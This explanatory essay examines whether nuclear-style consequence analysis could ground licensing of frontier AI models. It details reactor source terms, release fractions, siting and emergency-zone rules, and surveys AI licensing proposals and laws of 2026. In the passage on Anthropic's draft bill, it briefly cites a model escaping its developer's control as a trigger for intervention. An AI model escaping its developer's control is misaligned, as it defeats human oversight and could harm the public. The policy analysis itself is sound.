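# Consequence analysis in nuclear licensing and what could replace it in licensing frontier AI

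## What a licence has to decide

Under licensing, nobody may begin a hazardous activity until a public authority has approved it. Most countries regulate airliners, medicines and nuclear reactors this way. Since 2023, engineers, scholars and heads of AI companies have proposed licensing frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, and several of them took the nuclear regulator as their example. A nuclear regulator can calculate, for a particular reactor on a particular site, how much radioactive material a severe accident could release and what dose people nearby would receive. It can use the result to decide where the reactor may stand and how far out to plan an evacuation. There may be no comparable calculation for an AI model, in which case an AI licence has to be based on something else.

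### Permission before operation

Much of the law on dangerous conduct takes effect after somebody suffers harm, when a court awards damages or a prosecutor brings a charge. Under a licensing system, the applicant has to make its case before the plant starts operating, and the authority can refuse permission, attach conditions to it, or withdraw it later.

The US Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in 1946 and revised it in 1954 to bring private companies into nuclear power, according to a report by the safety engineers Guerra and Khlaaf for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation. Since 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has decided licence applications. Before it lets a power reactor operate, it must find *reasonable assurance of adequate protection* of public health and safety. "Reasonable assurance" is a standard of proof that requires the applicant to give good grounds,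 short of certainty, while "adequate protection" is a standard of safety that is less than perfect. The Act gives no number for either standard.

Deciding how much protection is adequate is only partly a technical matter. Chauncey Starr, the engineer who in 1969 set out the first formal framework for weighing the risks of civilian nuclear power, held that the level of risk a society accepts is inseparable from how its members perceive and value that risk. So the authority needs both an estimate of the harm the plant might do to people and a judgement about how much of that harm the public should have to bear. Guerra and Khlaaf think the process also serves to make the applicant reason about the plant's safety, compare designs, and explain to others why the plant is safe, all of which preparing an application requires.

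### Hazard, likelihood, consequence and risk

A kettle of boiling water on a kitchen counter is a *hazard*, a thing able to cause harm. The *likelihood* of an accident is how often somebody will knock the kettle over, say once in ten years. The *consequence* is the harm that follows if somebody does: a scald, mild or serious. *Risk* combines the two. In the simplest version an analyst lists the accidents that could happen, multiplies the likelihood *p* of each by its consequence *c*, and adds up the products:

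risk = p₁ × c₁ + p₂ × c₂ + …

Shortening a kettle's cord makes an accident less likely, and only half-filling the kettle makes an accident less harmful. Either change reduces the risk, but a single figure for risk doesn't show whether the likelihood or the consequence fell. An accident that injures one person every year and an accident that injures a thousand people once in a thousand years also have the same average of one injury a year, though few towns would consider them equally acceptable. That is one reason for a regulator to look at the consequence by itself.

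*Consequence analysis* estimates how much a given accident or misuse would harm the public if it happened, separately from how likely it is. For a kettle of hot water, the analyst assumes the kettle falls and estimates how bad the burn could be. That depends on the amount of water, its temperature and who is nearby, and it has an upper limit because the kettle can't spill more water than it holds. For a reactor, the analyst assumes a severe accident, estimates the source term (the amount, type, form and timing of the radioactive material released), and works out where the material would go and what dose people would receive.

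A *consequence pathway* is the chain of events and decisions by which a hazard leads to harm. For example, a kettle's cord hangs over the edge of a counter, a child pulls it, the kettle tips, and hot water lands on the child's skin. A physicist can calculate how hot the water will be when it lands, but cannot use physics to predict what the child will do.

American regulators came to numerical risk estimates in stages, which Guerra and Khlaaf trace through two government studies. WASH-1250, from 1973, introduced *design-basis accidents*, the accidents that a plant must withstand without harm to people or the environment, but did not try to quantify the effects of radiation. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, known as WASH-1400, estimated probabilities at three levels: damage to the core, release of radiation from the containment structure, and illness or death among the people exposed. It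 had serious gaps, including uncertain data on equipment reliability and the omission of causes such as earthquakes and ageing components. The NRC moved away from the study in 1979. These particular gaps all affect estimates of how likely an accident is. A large part of the appeal of consequence analysis is that a regulator who distrusts those estimates can still ask what an accident would do to people living nearby.

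### Proposals to license AI like a reactor

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should set up an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke licences. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) notes that he has also suggested a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for AI. In the same period Altman and two OpenAI colleagues proposed an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed something similar. The IAEA inspects countries, mainly to detect whether they are diverting nuclear material to weapons, whereas the NRC decides whether a particular plant may run.

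Heidy Khlaaf took up the second model in an October 2023 *Time* article, *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy*. She argued that AI should meet the kind of safety engineering requirements that nuclear plants have to meet. Her argument is about ordinary industrial safety and has little to do with the atomic bomb.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field and sorted them into four groups: the early history of the technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. The last group is fairly new and, in Hatz's judgement, quite optimistic. In it, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues propose "affirmative safety", under which a developer must demonstrate that its activities keep certain risks below limits fixed in advance. Other writers in the group want a single outside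 body with deep technical expertise, oversight that covers development and testing as well as deployment, or a duty to report incidents. Most of these lessons concern institutions and procedure. The lessons Hatz collects don't include a method for working out how much harm a given model could do, although a developer could hardly show that a risk is below a limit without one.

Klyman and Piliero reject the comparison between AI and nuclear technology. They argue that both depend on scarce physical inputs (enriched uranium or plutonium for nuclear technology, advanced chips for AI) but differ in most other important ways. A nuclear programme has a recognisable line between peaceful and military use, whereas the same AI model can help a chemist find a drug and a terrorist make a nerve agent. Reactors and centrifuges are hard to move unnoticed, while anyone can copy the file containing a published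 model. Private firms also dominate AI development. Klyman and Piliero report that companies built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two.

These objections mainly concern weapons and stopping the spread of a technology. They leave open whether a domestic regulator could examine one model from one company, and the two authors themselves want governments to require rigorous risk assessments in secure facilities before a company deploys an advanced system. Hatz thinks that critics of the analogy expect too much of it. She considers it useful to find that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI, and to learn why.

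Other supporters of testing before release have proposed different precedents. In June 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, cited the Federal Aviation Administration, according to The Decoder's article *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. He wanted AI models to pass technical inspection before release, as aircraft do, and a government agency to have the power to block or withdraw those that fail.

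### The law in December 2026

No federal or state law in the United States requires developers to get approval before training or releasing a frontier model. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to notify the European Commission, but they do not have to wait for its approval. China's rules come closest to a licence. Under its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, a company whose service could sway public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Much of that review concerns what a public service tells its users, and it does not cover the training of models.

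The main federal instrument in the United States is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The head of the National Security Agency uses the test to determine which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Under section 3(c), these provisions cannot be read to authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), identified weaknesses in a voluntary scheme: a major developer can decline to take part, the definition of a covered model may be narrow,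 and the review may be too short to find the danger.

It is hard to tell from outside how voluntary the scheme is in practice. The administration finished the framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News's *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still unpublished in mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called it a "de facto" licensing system. In June, the administration made Anthropic suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. That gives the label some support, because the government did this without a licensing statute.

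A second voluntary instrument is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September. Its signatories promised internal controls, internal teams to check those controls, outside auditors, and review by an independent committee of the board. The law firm Baker Botts, in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), found no formal enforcement mechanism in it. On 3 December the companies agreed to have an internal team and an external auditor by the end of 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January 2027, CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A licensing authority would need a good deal more than the government's own testing centre has. The Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) that the centre has about $10 million a year and no permanent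 leader, and that it has stopped publishing its research.

State law is firmer. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes statutes in California, New York and Illinois that centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Large developers must register with New York by 1 January 2027 and, from that date, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*. The state learns from registration who is building frontier models, but registration does not give it a decision to make about any model.

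Federal legislation has largely stalled, but Stanton expects it to move once Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January (*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, 2026). The bill that most resembles reactor licensing comes from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would ban superintelligence and require government authorisation to develop certain advanced models and approval before they are deployed. The bill was still in committee in November, according to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (Tom's Guide, 2026).

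Other proposals would let developers proceed unless the government steps in. Senate negotiators want the government to be able to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). On 30 November Amodei asked for mandatory risk assessments before training and for a power to block models that fail independent tests (as summarised in Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). Hours later Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people (The Business Times, *‘Beyond our control’*, 2026). If the authority does nothing, an applicant for a licence must wait, while a developer who faces only a blocking power may go ahead.

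Anthropic's draft bill goes furthest in specifying when the government could intervene. According to Baker Botts's *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Department of Commerce could ask a federal judge to halt a model only if the danger was foreseeable, imminent and came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The harm would also have to exceed $1 billion in damage or leave more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The firm says no incident disclosed by the leading laboratories has reached $1 billion in damage or caused widespread deaths. The department would therefore have to persuade the judge with an estimate of harm that has not yet happened, which would require a method for producing that estimate.

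### The argument in numbered form

The case for thinking that the nuclear method cannot supply that estimate runs as follows.

1. A reactor holds a known and finite amount of radioactive material, and this limits what an accident can release.
2. The released material spreads by physical processes, and its effect weakens with distance.
3. A regulator can therefore calculate the dose at a given distance from the reactor, and derive siting rules and emergency zones from it.
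4. Harm from a general-purpose AI model has neither property: nothing in the model limits the harm, and the harm does not weaken with distance.
5. A licensing authority for AI therefore needs another basis for its decisions.

Premise 4 combines several claims that people often make together. One is that AI harm is *diffuse*, meaning it is spread over many people and places with no central site. Another is that it is *human-mediated*, meaning it happens through the actions of intermediaries, which can be people, organisations or computer systems. A third is that it is *unbounded*, meaning nobody can derive an upper limit on it from known properties of the model. One of these claims can be true while another is false. The child in the kitchen is an intermediary, but the harm is still bounded because the kettle holds only a litre and a half.

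The step to 5 also depends on an unstated premise, that a reactor licence rests on the calculation in premise 3. The NRC must find reasonable assurance, and an applicant might provide part of that assurance in other ways, such as with evidence that the plant's safety systems work.

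## How a reactor's contents limit what it can release

Because a reactor can't release more radioactive material than it contains, engineers can calculate an upper limit on the release before the plant is built. Regulators have seldom used that limit alone, because it is far above what most accidents would release. They have instead relied on a lower limit, which depends on assumptions about how the fuel melts and whether the building around the reactor stays sealed.

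### What the core holds

A reactor makes heat by splitting atoms of uranium and plutonium. Many of the fragments, called fission products, are radioactive. The reactor's *inventory* is the amount of each radioactive substance in it, measured in becquerels. One becquerel is one radioactive decay per second, and a petabecquerel (PBq) is 10¹⁵ becquerels.

The inventory follows from the reactor's power and how long the fuel has been in use. One watt of heat takes about 31 billion fissions a second, and roughly 3 in every 100 fissions produce an atom of iodine-131. Half of any quantity of iodine-131 decays within eight days, so after a couple of months of steady running it decays as fast as the reactor makes it. The three reactors that were operating at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan when the tsunami struck in March 2011 produced about 6,100 megawatts of heat between them at full power. Their iodine-131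 inventory was therefore about

6.1 × 10⁹ watts × 3.1 × 10¹⁰ fissions per second per watt × 0.029 ≈ 5.5 × 10¹⁸ becquerels, or 5,500 PBq.

The Japan Atomic Energy Agency calculated about 6,000 PBq using a detailed computer model of the fuel. The rough calculation is low partly because plutonium, which builds up in the fuel, yields more iodine-131 than uranium does.

Caesium-137 has a half-life of 30 years, so it keeps accumulating for as long as the fuel stays in the core. By the same arithmetic, the three reactors produced about 270 PBq of it in each year at full power. The agency's figure for the amount in the cores in March 2011 was 700 PBq, a little over two and a half years' production.

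### From the fuel to the open air

Three barriers stand between the fission products and the public: the fuel with its metal cladding, the sealed system that carries the coolant, and the containment, a strong building designed to hold whatever leaks from the other two. For each substance,

release = inventory × f(fuel) × f(coolant system) × f(containment)

where each *f* is the share of the substance reaching a barrier that gets past it. Multiplying the shares up to a given stage gives the *release fraction* at that stage. No share can be greater than 1, so the release can never be greater than the inventory.

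A *source term* describes a release, but the phrase can refer to different stages of it. Accident reports often use it for what reaches the open air. US siting rules apply it earlier, to what leaves the core and enters the containment. In a rule for very small reactors that the NRC (2026) proposed in May, "source term" means what leaves the fuel, and "fission product release" means what reaches the environment after the plant's barriers have held some of it back.

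The share that escapes varies greatly between substances, mainly because some boil off at much lower temperatures than others. Xenon and krypton are gases that barely react with anything, so nearly all of them escape from molten fuel. They irradiate people as the cloud passes, then disperse. Strontium is much less volatile, and plutonium less volatile still, so most of both stays in the fuel.

Iodine-131 and caesium-137 matter most because they evaporate readily and the body takes them up. Iodine collects in the thyroid, and children who drink milk from cows on contaminated pasture can receive high doses within weeks. Almost all of the iodine-131 decays within three months. Caesium-137 settles on soil and buildings and emits penetrating gamma radiation for decades, so it largely determines how long land remains contaminated.

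Fukushima provides a worked example for caesium. The UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) put the release to the air at between 6 and 20 PBq in its 2013 report, and used a figure of 10 PBq in its later one. Dividing by the inventory gives

10 PBq ÷ 700 PBq ≈ 0.014.

About 1.4% of the caesium in the three cores reached the air, with a range of roughly 1% to 3%. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency estimated that about 20% ended up in the water that flooded the basements. At least a fifth of the caesium therefore left the fuel, but no more than about one-fifteenth of that became airborne outside the plant, and water caught most of the rest.

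### Three accidents compared

The estimates below cover releases to the air. Most are from UNSCEAR, but the xenon figure for Fukushima is from the International Atomic Energy Agency. The percentages are shares of the core inventory.

| Accident | Xenon-133 (PBq) | Iodine-131 (PBq) | Caesium-137 (PBq) | State of the containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, US, 1979 (one reactor) | about 370, including other noble gases | about 0.00055 (less than a millionth) | no significant release | held |
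| Chernobyl, USSR, 1986 (one reactor) | about 6,500 (all of it) | about 1,760 (55%) | about 85 (30%) | no full containment; explosion opened the building |
| Fukushima Daiichi, Japan, 2011 (three reactors) | 6,000–12,000 (half or more) | 100–500 (2–8%) | 6–20 (1–3%) | overheated and leaked |

The iodine inventories at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl were similar, at around 2,500 and 3,200 PBq, yet Chernobyl released about three million times as much iodine. About half the core melted at Three Mile Island, but the iodine dissolved in water and the containment kept nearly all of it in. At Chernobyl, an explosion threw parts of the core into the open and a fire carried fission products upward for days. The difference in releases came almost entirely from the barriers, which a regulator cannot assess from the inventory.

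### The bound that proved too large to use

An analyst can therefore set two upper limits on a release. The *absolute* bound is the release if the whole inventory escapes, so that every *f* in the formula is 1. The *credible* bound is the largest release that the physics of an accident in that plant could plausibly produce. For caesium at Fukushima, the absolute bound was 700 PBq, about 70 times the estimated release.

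In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory calculated something close to the absolute bound in a study for the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The study, known as WASH-740, considered a reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat about 30 miles from a large city. In the worst case, half of all the fission products escaped into the air and the weather carried them toward people. The laboratory estimated that this would cause up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage. The estimate fell as low as zero deaths if the containment stayed intact or the weather was more favorable.

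The upper figure was of little use to a regulator. It depended on the reactor's power, the weather and the number of people downwind, so a plant with an excellent containment got the same figure as a plant with none. A siting rule based on it would have kept large reactors away from every city and given their designers no credit for making them safer. The release it assumed was also more severe than in any accident since. Even Chernobyl, which released more than half its iodine, released only about 5% of its strontium-90. The experts the laboratory consulted thought the assumed release very unlikely, but their guesses ranged from one chance in 100,000 to one in a billion per reactor per year, which was too wide a range to use in correcting the figure.

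The study did help Congress decide how to insure the industry, because the size of the worst loss matters to insurance regardless of its probability. Brookhaven revisited the work in 1964 and 1965 for the larger reactors then on order, and in its drafts it estimated as many as 45,000 deaths. The AEC did not publish a new report, and the papers were not released until 1973.

### The release that regulators chose to assume

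The AEC settled on a credible bound in 1962. J. J. DiNunno and three colleagues at the commission wrote a technical report, TID-14844, that gave applicants a standard release to assume. Callan (1998), in *Rulemaking Plan for Implementation of Revised Source Term at Operating Reactors*, a paper to the NRC's commissioners, sets out its figures:

- 100% of the noble gases in the core enter the containment;
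- 50% of the iodine does, and half of that sticks to surfaces inside, which leaves 25% of the core's iodine in the air;
- 1% of the remaining fission products, which the report calls solids, does.

All of this enters the containment as soon as the accident begins. Analysts left out the 1% of solids when they calculated doses to the public, but used it for other purposes, such as checking that equipment would survive the radiation.

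For the Fukushima reactors' 6,000 PBq of iodine-131, the method assumes that 3,000 PBq enters the containments and 1,500 PBq remains airborne there. If the containments leak 0.1% of their air a day, about 1.5 PBq would escape on the first day, before any filtering. The method assumes severe damage to the core, since much of the fuel must melt to release half its iodine, but it makes the mild assumption that the containment keeps leaking at the rate its designers expected.

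This calculation influenced the design of plants as well as the choice of sites. Callan reports that iodine usually produced the dose closest to the legal limit, so engineers designed containment sprays and charcoal filters to remove it.

Research after Three Mile Island showed that the 1962 report was wrong in several respects, and in 1995 the NRC published a revised account, NUREG-1465. It sorts fission products by their physical and chemical behaviour into eight groups instead of three, and spreads the release over several hours and five phases. Radioactive coolant escapes first, then the gas that has collected between the fuel and its cladding. After about 30 minutes, major core damage begins as the fuel melts inside the reactor vessel. If the accident continues, molten material breaks through the vessel and reacts with the concrete below, and later some of the material deposited inside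 the vessel evaporates again. For the accidents that a plant's design must withstand, the NRC staff uses only the first three phases.

NUREG-1465 also changed the assumed form of most of the iodine, from elemental iodine, a vapour, in the 1962 method to caesium iodide, which forms fine particles that sprays and water can remove more easily. The assumed amounts of noble gas and iodine stayed broadly similar, but the amount of caesium changed far more. The 1962 method counted caesium as one of the solids and assumed that 1% of it was released. NUREG-1465 assumes that about 25% enters the containment of a boiling-water reactor, the type at Fukushima, by the end of the melting phase.

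Fukushima supports the newer figure. If the older 1% figure were right, only 7 PBq of caesium-137 would have entered the containments, but 6 to 20 PBq reached the open air and the basement water held about 140 PBq more. The NRC had let existing plants keep the 1962 assumptions because its staff judged in 1994 that the older method still protected the public adequately. That judgement may have been reasonable for plants whose containments hold, since the method greatly overstates how fast iodine enters the containment and how hard it is to remove, but it is much less reassuring where a containment fails.

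A reactor's contents do limit what it can release, but regulators did not get the number they used from the inventory alone. They also had to judge that the containment would hold, which is a judgement about likelihood. A regulator who uses consequence analysis because they distrust probability estimates therefore still relies on one here, in the form of a fixed assumption with no stated probability.

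### Hypothetical and credible accidents

Regulators distinguish two kinds of accident that a consequence analysis can assume. A *maximum hypothetical accident* is assumed to be worse than any considered credible. The analyst postulates a severe, physically possible release but does not have to show how it could happen or how likely it is. A *maximum credible accident* is the worst that could realistically happen given the plant's technology, safety systems and operating conditions, and the applicant must support that description with evidence.

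Both methods use pessimistic assumptions about what follows the release. *Proposed 10 CFR Part 57* (Dickson, Balazik and Kennedy, 2026), a briefing on the proposed rule for very small reactors, lists assumptions common to both: a large source term from core damage, the highest permitted leak rate, unfavourable weather, and a person who stands in the middle of the plume and takes no protective action.

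The NRC acknowledges that two identical reactors could end up with different site boundaries because their owners chose different methods. Using the hypothetical accident takes less analysis but usually requires more land and puts more of the plant's components under strict safety rules. An owner who pays for the detailed study can justify a smaller release and a closer boundary. The NRC accepts both results because the dose at the boundary stays under the same limit. The boundary's location therefore depends partly on how much the applicant has proved about the plant, as well as on the hazard inside it.

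### A limit on fuel for very small reactors

The same proposal, known as Part 57, is the nearest the NRC has come to putting a limit on the contents of a reactor beside a limit on the harm from an accident. It would open a faster route to a licence for microreactors, which produce from a few kilowatts to several tens of megawatts, and for other reactors of comparable risk. An applicant would have to meet two numerical conditions:

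1. The reactor contains no more than 10 tonnes of thorium, uranium and plutonium.
2. After a maximum hypothetical or maximum credible accident, nobody outside the site boundary would receive more than 1 rem for the duration of the accident.

The rem is the US unit of radiation dose to a person, equal to 10 millisieverts. The reactor must also have certain physical features, including a natural tendency to lose power as it heats up and a passive means of cooling.

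The limit on fuel is needed only because the dose calculation is not fully trustworthy. The NRC describes the limit as an extra layer of protection against very unlikely events that go beyond the analysed accident. Less fuel means less material to release and less decay heat, the heat that fission products keep producing after shutdown. The agency chose the limit by comparing the amount of fuel in a range of designs. Large conventional reactors held about 71 to 154 tonnes at the start of an operating cycle, and one large molten-salt design held about 43. The other designs held 9.3 tonnes or less, so a limit of 10 tonnes falls in a wide gap between the small designs and the large ones.

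Ten tonnes is still a loose limit on what could escape. The Fukushima cores held roughly 260 tonnes of uranium and 700 PBq of caesium-137, or about 2.7 PBq per tonne. At that ratio a 10-tonne core would contain 27 PBq, more than all three Fukushima reactors released to the air. A design that keeps its fuel in use longer would hold more caesium-137 per tonne. The amount of iodine-131 depends mostly on the reactor's power, which the rule doesn't cap. Assurance that people nearby would be safe therefore comes mainly from the dose calculation and the barriers included in it. The NRC asked the public whether a test based on how fast the fuel would heat up might work better than a limit on mass.

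The fuel limit applies to each reactor, so a site with twenty reactors could hold 200 tonnes, but the dose limit applies to the whole plant. Dickson and colleagues say an applicant must consider an event, such as an earthquake, that damages every reactor at once.

Reactors with a small calculated release would be licensed on much easier terms. The NRC would define no emergency planning zone around them, and its summary page, *Proposed Part 57*, says they could be sited in places that include population centres. According to the National Law Review, a complete application could lead to an operating licence in 6 to 12 months if construction and any hearing went smoothly.

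Part 57 is not yet final. The comment period closed on 15 June 2026. In May the NRC staff expected to publish the final rule on 1 December, but the agency's rulemaking plan has since given 26 January 2027 as the target. In October the NRC finished a separate rule that lets applicants reuse test data from government demonstration reactors. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* describes it as the first major reactor rule completed under the 2025 executive order that also prompted Part 57.

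## How a release becomes a siting rule and an emergency zone

An estimate of a release is of little use to the people who choose sites or plan evacuations until somebody converts it into a dose at a particular place. An analyst does this in five steps:

1. Fix the release: which substances escape, how much of each, and over how long.
2. Choose the weather, and estimate how far the cloud spreads as the wind carries it.
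3. Calculate the dose to a person at each distance downwind.
4. Compare those doses with a limit.
5. Find the distance at which the dose falls to the limit, and draw it on a map.

Calculating the release, its spread and the resulting dose is mostly physics. But regulators choose the dose limit, and a different limit would move the boundaries around the reactor even if the reactor stayed the same.

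### From a release to a dose

Turbulence spreads a radioactive cloud sideways and upward as it drifts, so the same material fills more and more air. For a steady release near the ground, the standard formula for the middle of the plume is

concentration = release rate ÷ (π × wind speed × sideways spread × vertical spread).

Both spreads grow with distance and depend on the weather. The plume widens quickly on a windy afternoon. Analysts usually assume weather like that of a calm, clear night because it keeps the plume narrow and concentrated.

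The 1962 method for estimating releases gave about 1.5 PBq of iodine-131 leaking from the three Fukushima reactors on the first day. One reactor's share would be 0.5 PBq over the day, or about 0.042 PBq in the first two hours. Suppose this happens on a night with little turbulence and a wind of one metre per second. One kilometre away, the plume has spread about 38 metres sideways and 12 metres upward. A person who stands in the middle of it for those two hours, breathing about a third of a litre of air a second, inhales about 10 million becquerels. Each million gives an adult's thyroid about 29 rem, so the dose is about 290 rem. At two kilometres, the same calculation gives roughly 90 rem.

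### Three distances around a reactor

*Determination of exclusion area, low population zone, and population center distance*, a section of the siting rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR Part 100), has tied three distances to this kind of calculation since 1962.

- The *exclusion area* is the land around the reactor where the owner controls access. A person at its boundary for the first two hours of the release must not receive more than 25 rem to the whole body, or more than 300 rem to the thyroid from iodine.
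- The *low population zone* surrounds the exclusion area and has few enough residents for the authorities to evacuate or otherwise protect them. The same two doses apply to a person who stays at its outer edge while the entire cloud passes.
- The *population centre distance* runs from the reactor to the nearest edge of a densely populated place, meaning one with more than about 25,000 residents. It must be at least one and a third times the distance to the outer edge of the low population zone. If that edge is three miles out, the nearest such town must be at least four miles away.

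The reactor in the worked example would just meet the thyroid limit with an exclusion area one kilometre in radius. A filter that caught nine-tenths of the iodine would cut the thyroid dose at that boundary to 29 rem. The owner could then draw the boundary much closer, until the whole-body dose reached its own limit, so equipment can substitute for distance. In the original statement of the rule, regulators looked to operating experience for a firmer basis for weighing engineered safeguards against isolation.

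According to a footnote in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Determination of exclusion area, low population zone, and population center distance* (2012), the two doses are reference values for judging sites against very unlikely accidents and are not meant as acceptable doses for the public in an emergency. The distances did not follow from the dose limits alone. A note to the 1962 rule refers applicants to a sample calculation whose distances "roughly" reflected the siting practice of the time, which suggests that the commission was partly writing down decisions it had already made.

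Applications filed since January 1997 fall under a later part of the rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Non-seismic siting criteria*. It keeps the three distances and requires the applicant to study how air disperses material at the site. A single figure of 25 rem replaces the separate dose limits for body and thyroid, and combines radiation from outside the body with the dose from inhaled material. In the recent framework for advanced reactors, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Population-related considerations* applies that figure to any two-hour period after the release begins. This matters because later research spread the assumed release over several hours, so the dose may not be highest in the first two.

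At a site with several reactors, the applicant calculates the distances for each reactor separately if an accident in one could not start an accident in another. If the reactors are connected closely enough that an accident in one could endanger the others, the applicant must assume that they all release material at once, unless it can justify a smaller release.

### Ten miles for the plume and fifty for food

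State and local officials need to know how far from a plant to prepare sirens, evacuation routes and shelters, and the siting distances do not determine this. In 1976 a group of state radiation officials asked the NRC to name the most severe accident they should plan for. A joint task force of the NRC and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), led by Collins, Grimes and Galpin (1978), replied in *Planning Basis for the Development of State and Local Government Radiological Emergency Response Plans*, usually known as NUREG-0396.

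Officials could justify either doing no planning, because a serious release was unlikely, or planning for the worst accident physically possible, however remote. The task force, Collins and colleagues, planned for a spectrum of accidents rather than a single one, and described what an official would need to know about them: how far away people might need protection, how soon and for how long, and from which radioactive substances.

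They measured the need for protection with *protective action guides*, which are projected doses at which officials should act, for example by ordering people to leave. The task force stressed that a guide is only a trigger for action, not an acceptable dose, and that a plan can succeed even if some people receive more, since its purpose is to reduce doses. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 91-72* (1991) passed on the EPA's clarification that evacuation should normally begin at a projected dose of 1 rem, a twenty-fifth of the dose used for siting.

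The task force proposed two *emergency planning zones*. One covers the passing plume, which can expose people for hours or days through the air and from material on the ground. The other covers food and water, where exposure can continue for months. An NRC summary gives four considerations behind the plume zone's radius of about 10 miles:

- In the accidents that a plant's design must withstand, doses outside the zone would not exceed the guides.
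- In most core melts, they would not exceed the guides either.
- In the worst core melts, immediately life-threatening doses would generally not occur outside the zone.
- Detailed planning within 10 miles would give officials a substantial base from which to expand the response.

The words "most" and "generally" imply that some accidents would require protection beyond 10 miles, and that a few might kill people at that distance. The last consideration is about organisation and would also support many other distances.

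The task force took its probabilities from the 1975 Reactor Safety Study. It assumed that a core had melted, which the study estimated at about one chance in 20,000 per reactor per year, and plotted the chance of a person's whole-body dose exceeding 1, 5, 50 or 200 rem at each distance. The plotted chances are therefore conditional on a melted core, but they still depend on how likely each kind of release and weather is to follow. Collins and colleagues acknowledged that reviewers disputed parts of the study and that it was of limited use for any particular plant, but wrote that its results "served to confirm" their judgement that planning to a standard distance was prudent.

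The radius of the food zone depended heavily on the dose guideline. Officials can protect milk by keeping cows off contaminated pasture, and the task force expected them to do so at a projected dose of about 1.5 rem to an infant's thyroid. The NRC copy shows that a zone of about 25 miles would have been enough under the 10-rem guideline then in force. The stricter 1.5-rem guideline doubled the radius to 50 miles and quadrupled the area.

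In 1978 these were only the task force's views, according to the foreword by Collins and colleagues. The NRC proposed adding the zones to its regulations after the accident at Three Mile Island, and adopted them in 1980.

### Scaling the zone to the reactor

A fixed radius takes no account of how much a particular reactor could release. An invented example shows how much that can matter. Suppose an accident gives a dose of 10 rem at 1 mile, and the dose falls with distance *d*, in miles, to the power 1.5:

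dose = 10 ÷ *d*^1.5 rem

The dose reaches 1 rem where *d*^1.5 = 10, which is at about 4.6 miles. If a smaller reactor releases a hundredth as much under the same conditions, the dose at 1 mile is 0.1 rem, and it reaches 1 rem at

*d* = 0.1^(2/3) ≈ 0.2 miles.

That is about 380 yards, which may lie inside the site. A 10-mile zone around such a plant would have more than 2,000 times the area of the circle in which anyone could receive 1 rem. Uncertainty about the release also makes the distance uncertain. If the true release is ten times the estimate, the 1-rem line is 4.6 times as far from the plant.

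The NRC's *Emergency Preparedness for Small Modular Reactors and Other New Technologies*, a final rule of November 2023, added 10 CFR 50.160, an optional way to size the emergency zone for the individual plant. It covers reactors that produce less than 1,000 megawatts of heat, reactors that do not use ordinary water as a coolant, and certain facilities that produce no power, such as those that make medical isotopes. Guidance for research reactors had already set a precedent. For research reactors of up to 50 megawatts, the zones range from the edge of the operating area to 800 metres beyond it.

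Under the 2023 rule, the plume zone is the area where an accident could give a person more than 1 rem over 96 hours and where officials need to have planned prompt protective measures. The applicant must consider the likelihood, source terms and timing of accidents, and the weather. The plan must also describe how officials would keep contaminated food and water from people, but it needs no fixed 50-mile zone. The NRC left large water-cooled reactors out of the rule because they already had working rules and their owners had shown no clear interest in changing them.

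In July 2026 the agency proposed to extend the approach to every power reactor. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would make three main changes to the zones:

- The plume zone would generally have a radius of about 2 to 10 miles.
- A reactor producing less than 300 megawatts of heat could have a zone that ends at the site boundary, without extensive analysis by the applicant.
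- The 50-mile food zone would disappear. Plans would still have to describe how to protect food and water, and the agency expects digital mapping and drones to help officials find contamination as it occurs.

Any applicant could also ask for a zone calculated for its own plant. The operator of an existing plant could apply to change the plant's zone, but only after the state, local and tribal authorities agreed.

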